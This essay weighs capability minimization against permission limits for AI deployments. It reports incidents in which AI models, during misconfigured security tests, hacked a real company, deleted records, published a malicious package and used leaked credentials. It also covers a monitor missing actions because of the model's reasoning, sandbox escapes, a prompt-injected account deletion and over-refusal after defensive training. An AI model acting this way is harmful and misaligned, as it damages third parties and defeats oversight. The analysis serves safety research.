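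A deployer can also combine the two kinds of system. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) used a fine-tuned encoder to sort survey responses and sent a response to a general-purpose model only when the encoder's confidence was below 0.5. This reached an F1 score of 97.5 per cent at 4.4 per cent of the cost of using the general-purpose model for every response. The general-purpose model was GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but the same arrangement would work with a current model.

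The arrangement depends on the classifier giving low confidence scores to letters it is likely to misclassify. If it was trained only on English letters, it may misclassify a Polish one with high confidence, so the council might use a simple language check to send letters in other languages directly to the general model. If the classifier could then handle nine letters in ten, only the remaining tenth would go to an outside company, and the council would have to justify using the general-purpose model only for those letters.

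## Capability minimization as a safety principle

If the council's classifier can handle nine letters in ten as well as a general-purpose model, the council could stop using the general-purpose model for those letters, but that would not necessarily make anyone safer. Capability minimization, which means giving a system no more capability than its purpose requires, is based on the assumption that it would. The idea comes from an old computer security rule about permissions, and the reasoning behind that rule does not apply to a model's abilities without further argument.

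### From least privilege to bounded AI

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. Under this principle, a program that prints payslips may read the payroll but not change it. The program then can't alter the payroll even if it has a bug or an attacker takes control of it, and this holds whether or not anyone foresaw the problem.

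The same paper recommended making protection mechanisms small and simple enough to inspect line by line, and easy enough to use that people would routinely apply them correctly. Both recommendations matter in the debate over narrow AI systems, which supporters say are easier to inspect and critics say are less convenient.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, later applied similar reasoning to a system's own abilities. Their "principle of minimality" concerns the first AI advanced enough to be extremely dangerous. Under it, every small increase in the AI's power adds a little danger, so its builders should use it only for the least dangerous plan that would stop later systems from causing a catastrophe. That plan may involve some risky-looking actions, as long as it requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. For example, the builders might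 let the AI routinely search for strategies within one field but require their approval for any search across all fields.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different limit in 2012. A "tool AI" would answer questions and recommend actions, like a route planner, and a person would decide whether to act. Critics replied that people would have a constant incentive to turn tools into agents, because systems that act on their own are more useful.

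More recent proposals for "bounded AI" would allow a system to be extremely good at some things, provided it lacks the combination of abilities that could cause unlimited harm before anyone interrupted it. Supporters often cite the protein prediction system AlphaFold as an example. They accept that the approach suits some fields badly, such as medical research, where the abilities that bring the greatest benefits may be hard to separate from those that could do the greatest damage.

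In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries included a version of the idea in a consensus statement on AI safety research, produced after a meeting in Singapore in May. The statement associates risk with high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at a task). AlphaFold has only intelligence, and a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but the contributors see a negligible risk of losing control of it because it could only drive. They consider systems with all three properties the hardest to control. They also point out that many tasks do not need the most intelligent models, and call for research on matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of its use.

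That is close to capability minimization, but it is a research priority rather than a rule for deployers. A companion text on AI agents puts least privilege first among ten principles and defines it as limiting an agent's "capabilities" to the minimum necessary for its current task. But nearly all the measures it recommends limit the agent's permissions, for example by restricting its tools, isolating its computing environment and requiring fresh authorisation for unusual actions. An agent could comply with all of them and still run on the most capable model available.

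### Permissions, autonomy and capability

Limits on what a system is permitted to do differ from limits on its autonomy and capability. Autonomy is how much a system may do before a person has to make a decision, and capability is what it could do if nothing stopped it. A thermostat has complete autonomy but almost no capability. A language model that drafts contracts is very capable, but it has very little autonomy if a lawyer checks its drafts.

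The table applies each kind of limit to the council's letter-sorting agent and to the water company's pump-scheduling agent.

| Limit | Council's agent | Pump agent | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Cannot open tax records | Can reach only the pump controls | Misuse of whatever it can still reach |
| Autonomy | A clerk approves each email | An engineer approves each schedule | Mistakes that the clerk or engineer misses |
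| Capability | A classifier replaces it | An optimisation program replaces it | Wrong labels and bad schedules |

Most people who work on AI safety accept limits on permissions, and many accept limits on autonomy. The argument for also limiting capability has five premises:

1. Surplus capability gives a system more ways to do harm.
2. Narrow systems are easier to test and oversee.
3. Giving up breadth sacrifices little safety.
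4. Narrower deployments reduce the total risk from AI.
5. Deployers will comply at a bearable cost.

### Does surplus capability add ways to do harm?

If a system cannot write software, no bug, hidden instruction or bad judgement of its own can lead it to write malicious software. Removing an ability therefore protects even against causes nobody has thought of, as the security principle of least privilege does.

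A recent review by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, offers some support for capability minimization. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

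Reviewers who doubt a company's safeguards but still think the risk is low must believe that a lack of capability can keep people safe. But the review concerned the models' overall capability, so it does not show that the council's agent is more dangerous because it can translate Polish. The finding supports banning a short list of dangerous abilities at least as well as it supports removing every ability a deployer does not need.

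Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the harm an agent does comes from the authority it uses. They write auth(a) for the authority that an action a exercises and A for the authority that the user granted. An action exceeds the agent's authority when

auth(a) ⊄ A,

meaning that it uses some authority outside the grant. Take a command to delete user 7731. The words are harmless, and the deletion is fine if the account's owner asked for it. It is harmful if the command came from a stranger's email. The model often cannot tell which, because the text it reads does not contain a reliable record of what the user authorised. Li and Zhao therefore want software outside the model to compare each proposed action with such a record, and to permit it, narrow it or refer it to a person.

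Models reportedly exceed their authority even when nobody is attacking them. In one study, they kept to least privilege from start to finish on fewer than 15 per cent of requests. They choose broader tools because those tools require fewer details and are easier to call. A tool that works on the whole account, for example, doesn't need the name of a folder. Restricting the available tools would prevent this overreach without making the model less capable.

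Four incidents at Anthropic test this objection. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of how its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the tests incorrectly, leaving the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

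In some ways the incidents support Li and Zhao. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. A rule against unneeded capability would also have left the ability to hack in place, because the tests existed to measure it.

But once the access restriction had failed, the damage depended on what the model could do. To publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library that supplies most Python software, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address. It first tried to buy a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. A conventional vulnerability scanner with the same faulty connection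 might have probed the wrong computer, but it could not have opened an email account. Limiting capability can therefore reduce the damage when someone sets the permissions wrongly.

Some jobs also require the dangerous access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model also took unauthorised actions. Li and Zhao's checker might have stopped them, but only if someone had specified what the model was allowed to do. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the model had no instructions on which systems it could attack, so the checker would have had little to compare its actions with. Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

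A sufficiently capable model may also defeat the restrictions on it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Supporters of bounded AI argue that external restraints work only when a system isn't capable enough to get around them.

The objection is strong for the council's agent because the council can list what the agent may access, and the ability to translate or write poetry would not help it escape those limits. The objection is weaker for the pump agent, which can find security flaws, because it would need that ability to get out of its isolated network.

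### Are narrow systems easier to test and oversee?

Relins and Birks give the most detailed argument that they are. Writing about the police, they go through the four properties public bodies usually want in an AI system.

**Accuracy.** To train a narrow system, the developer has to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, so the error rate is easy to calculate. A summary of a witness statement, by contrast, has no single correct version, and it can mislead by omitting an important detail even if every sentence in it is true. Tests can miss problems even where correctness seems easy to check. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 evaluation in which code written by general-purpose models often passed the automatic tests but was still unfit for use.

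**Bias.** A developer can compare a narrow system's error rates for different ethnic groups, then change the training data or method to reduce the gap. In free text, the bias may lie in the wording. A model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and the same behaviour in another as "distressed". Someone has to read many outputs closely to find this pattern, and the next version of the model may have different patterns. Relins and Birks also cite research on models that passed direct tests for bias but still associated race with crime when tested indirectly.

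**Explainability.** Someone can change a narrow system's inputs one at a time to see which affect the score, or choose a model simple enough to read. This can reveal before deployment that a system relies on an irrelevant detail. A general-purpose model writes its own explanation, which may sound convincing but have little to do with how it reached the answer. A police force that rents the model over the internet cannot examine its internal workings.

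**Accountability.** A risk score is clearly only one piece of information. The officer adds what they know about the case, makes the decision and is responsible for it. If a model writes the whole analysis, the officer can check it properly only by redoing it, which takes up the time the model was supposed to save. An officer who doesn't redo it may approve the analysis because it is well written. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

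All four points rest on the claim that an organisation has to define the task, look at the data and measure mistakes to build a narrow tool. It can write a prompt without doing any of this, so safety checks become optional. Relins and Birks also reject a lighter regime for low-stakes uses, because a supervisor may rely on a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger. They would pause all operational police use of general-purpose AI until researchers have ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks, and would give an independent body the power to end the pause and to withdraw permission later.

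A classifier that returns only a label cannot mislead its overseer with persuasive text, as a language model can. In its investigation, Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself a language model, on the record of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

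One objection is that narrow systems have a poor record. Relins and Birks concede this and cite studies of facial recognition, predictive policing and software that predicts reoffending. The police in Cardiff had not properly checked their face scanner for bias, the Dutch government kept SyRI's model secret, and Epic's sepsis tool did badly in hospitals after doing well in internal tests. A narrow task makes good testing possible, but the organizations that build or use the system may still fail to do it or to publish the results.

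Relins and Birks answer that researchers found many of these faults because the systems had defined tasks, and that a lesson about one facial recognition system often applies to the next. This is reasonable, but it offers little to the people those systems misjudged in the meantime. It also does not show that police forces with narrow tools make fewer harmful mistakes overall. Relins and Birks argue from existing research and do not test this.

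A more serious weakness is that much of the argument is about free text, which general-purpose models do not have to return. The council can measure how often its restricted model picks the wrong department and compare the error rates for letters in Polish and English, just as it would for the classifier. Relins and Birks would still put the restricted model in the same category as a chatbot, and they treat a whole chain of programs as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step. That definition seems too broad when the concern is accuracy or at least the measurable kinds of bias. Their point about explainability is stronger, because the council can examine a classifier on its own computers but not a model it rents.

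### Does breadth make a system safer?

Suppose a resident writes to complain about missed bin collections and mentions, near the end, that he no longer wants to live. A classifier trained only to choose departments would probably send the letter to the waste team. A general-purpose model is much better at interpreting such remarks and might recognise an emergency. If this happens often enough, replacing it with the classifier would make residents less safe.

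The restricted general-purpose model could not help this resident either, because none of its twelve labels means "urgent". Limiting the model to those labels stops it from doing harm, but also from raising an alarm. The council could add a thirteenth label for letters that a person must read at once. A classifier could use the same label, but it would need examples of such letters, and a small council may have only a handful.

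Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a general-purpose model or a narrow system prevents more harm in the same job, though some experiments come close.

Li and Zhao describe a test in which an agent could delete user accounts. Retrieved text contained an instruction to demonstrate this feature by removing a particular user, supposedly as part of quality testing. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist hidden instructions deleted the account, apparently because it had learned to recognise suspicious words and this instruction contained none. That version obeyed 78 per cent of attacks of this kind. The defensive training also made models fail at the first step of between 47 and 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the original model.

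This shows that further training can destroy a model's good judgement. That is a concern for anyone who plans to narrow a general-purpose model by fine-tuning it, particularly since fine-tuning on flawed code can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. But the training in this test was meant to make the model resist attacks, not to limit it to one task. Both versions could also delete accounts, whereas an email classifier without a deletion tool would not need to judge whether the request is genuine.

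The same reply applies to much of the argument about refusals. Refusal is a safety benefit only in a system that could have complied. A classifier does not need to refuse to help a user write a threatening letter, as a broad model might, because it cannot write letters.

Anthropic's incidents provide evidence both for and against capability minimization. Unlike a vulnerability scanner, a general-purpose model can reconsider an attack. An internal research model that had wrongly concluded it was attacking a replica of the internet stopped when it realised that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

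However, when Anthropic's researchers reran the internal model from points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack. Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A broad model's understanding of its situation can prevent harm, but in these cases it was not reliable enough to replace other safeguards.

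General-purpose models may become more dependable without being made narrower. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. This improvement did not require narrowing the models' capabilities. Anthropic thinks better training explains some of it. A version of Mythos 5 given more practice at tasks where the right response was to stop was less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. Still, 30 per cent is a high rate for severely harmful actions, and Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

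The amount of safety lost by using a narrow system depends on the job. A broad model is valuable when the main danger is that nobody notices something, as with the resident's letter, and it poses little risk if it can only return a label. When the main danger is a harmful action, as with the pumps, a program that cannot take the action is safer than a model that usually doesn't.

The council could use both, with a classifier to sort the letters and a general-purpose model only to look for signs of danger. The general-purpose model would then have to read every letter, so if the council rented it, an outside company would again process letters that the classifier alone would have kept on the council's own computers. This would improve safety but reduce privacy, and a principle based only on capability gives no basis for deciding which should take priority.

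### Do narrower deployments reduce the total risk?

If thousands of organisations replaced general-purpose agents with classifiers, attackers would have fewer agents to hijack, and a fault in a popular model would affect fewer deployments at once. Ordinary harms, such as leaked records and deleted files, should fall roughly in line with the number of risky agents organisations replace.

Capability minimization by the council protects its residents from the council's own mistakes. It does little to prevent other people's mistakes or catastrophic harms, because the general-purpose model still exists and criminals can look for it elsewhere.

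Much of the risk may also arise before a customer uses the model. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed happened during its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers catastrophic harm from misalignment unlikely to come from outside customers' use, compared with use inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers usually use their strongest models internally before customers can buy them.

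A supporter of capability minimization could answer that internal use is also deployment. A developer that wants to check its software for a known type of error could use a narrow tool instead of its newest model. But developers increasingly use their models to automate research, where broad capabilities are especially hard to give up.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that collective restraint in developing more powerful AI matters more than restraint by individual companies. A single cautious company can slow down without anybody else's agreement, but this can easily be inadequate because the companies that keep going still create the danger. Restraint by individual deployers has the same limitation, and they control even less of the danger. A council cannot slow a developer's training run by cancelling a subscription, although a large enough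 fall in demand might eventually reduce investment.

The other objection is that narrow tools can combine into a broad system. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege does not account for this because it is applied to each agent's permissions separately. An agent that cannot read tax records may still be able to approve another agent's request to read them, or to write a note that another agent acts on. Parisel's alternative, "least autonomy", is to assess what a group of agents could do through one another.

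The method starts by measuring how far apart two actions are in an organisation. For actions a and b on different resources, the distance is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0, a department as 1 and so on. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources.

Suppose the council has two agents. One sorts letters and can write notes in housing files. The other makes payments and can read the housing files and the finance department's bank records. Because the second agent can read what the first writes in the housing files, Parisel takes the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. Here that is the distance between the housing files and the bank records, which have only the whole council in common, so D is 0. If the bank records are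 sensitive enough for an F of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × ½, or about 0.88. If the second agent could read only other housing records of the same sensitivity, D would be 1 and the distance would be 1.75 × ⅛, or about 0.22.

The council chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and links two agents whenever their result reaches it, which here links only the first pair. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the permissions of every agent it can reach through these links, so the letter sorter's now includes making payments. A link is a warning that someone should examine the arrangement, but it isn't evidence that one agent can control the other. Parisel leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation, so a careless choice could hide a dangerous connection.

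On this measure, forty narrow agents with access to one another's files could have a wider reach than one broad agent with a short list of permissions. A council that replaced an office assistant with forty specialised tools would need to check the connections between the tools as well as each tool. Simple classifiers combine less easily, because a label can trigger only what somebody has programmed it to trigger. But two very limited programs could still do serious harm together, for example if the sorter's "fraud" label caused a second program to stop a resident's benefits automatically.

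Parisel's formula does not include the model's capability. It would give the same result for a weak model and a strong one with the same permissions, although the strong one could probably do more with a surprising connection. Least autonomy therefore fills a gap in least privilege but does not replace an argument about capability.

### Will deployers comply?

Convenience may be the strongest pressure against capability minimization. Relins and Birks point out that once an organisation has a general-purpose model, it can create a new application by writing a prompt. A narrow tool requires labelled data, a sound method and people with specialist skills. They see a safety benefit in this, because organisations build narrow tools slowly enough for regulators and researchers to keep up. But the slowness also gives busy managers a reason to use the general-purpose model instead.

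Staff often begin using general-purpose models before their employer has made any decision about them. Public bodies are also under pressure to save money. Relins and Birks cite a British government estimate that fully digital public services could save more than £45 billion a year, with AI automation playing a central part. They expect public services to adopt general-purpose AI, and accept that organisations will often find no workable narrow alternative.

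Even a company that studies AI safety can give too much weight to convenience. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate barrier. The other omitted these exercises and discouraged the model from asking users unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. This decision concerned training methods rather than how broad a system to use, and the evidence at the time was uncertain. Still, a council with no safety researchers would probably be at least as tempted by a more usable product.

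Competition adds to the pressure, as Carlsmith's analysis of a race between two countries to build superintelligence helps to show. In one example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But a country that expects its rival to go slowly has a strong reason to go slowly too, because rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable once each side expects it of the other.

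Deployers are in a worse position. Suppose two retailers use general-purpose agents to answer customers, and one considers switching to a system that handles fewer kinds of request. That retailer would bear the whole cost of any lost business, but its decision would hardly change the risk to society. Each retailer may prefer to keep its agent whatever the other does, even if both would like everyone to switch. Carlsmith thinks the race between countries need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but this situation is one. A rule that bound both retailers could solve it, within the legal limits on such rules, and liability for the harm an agent causes would also help.

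The problem is smaller where the deployer would suffer most of the harm itself. A water company, for example, already has reason to avoid damaging its pumps. For large, repetitive tasks, a narrow system may also be cheaper to run, so some companies will choose it for that reason alone. A small office that uses one general-purpose model for forty minor jobs is probably the least likely to comply.

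### What each side needs to be true

A rule for every deployer is hard to justify because all five premises must hold across most ordinary uses. The claim about total risk is the weakest part of the case if the main concern is catastrophe. It is much easier to defend if the aim is to prevent leaks and other local harms, but limits on permissions then become a stronger alternative.

A supporter who wants narrow systems only for especially dangerous jobs has to show much less. For the pump agent, they must show that replacing the general-purpose model with the optimisation program removes a way to do serious damage, that engineers can test the program, that the company can afford the change, and that the model's judgement would not have prevented more harm than the change does. They do not have to show that the change reduces the risk from AI in the rest of the world.

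Critics of capability minimization have to defend different claims depending on which alternative they prefer. Those who would limit the model's access can accept that narrow systems are easier to test, but they have to show that permissions will hold when staff make mistakes and when the model may be able to get around them. Those who would train broad models to behave well have to show that the models' judgement is dependable, and Anthropic's test results do not yet support this. Those who would regulate developers can accept almost everything claimed about the safety of an individual narrow system, and need only argue that deployers' choices have little effect on the largest risks.

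Supporters of narrow systems and supporters of access limits disagree mainly about how often permissions around a capable model fail, and how much worse the model's extra abilities make those failures. Researchers could test both questions by giving the council's agent, its restricted model and its classifier the same letters, including some with hidden instructions and some from people in danger. They could then deliberately set one permission wrongly, and count the harms each system caused and the emergencies it missed.
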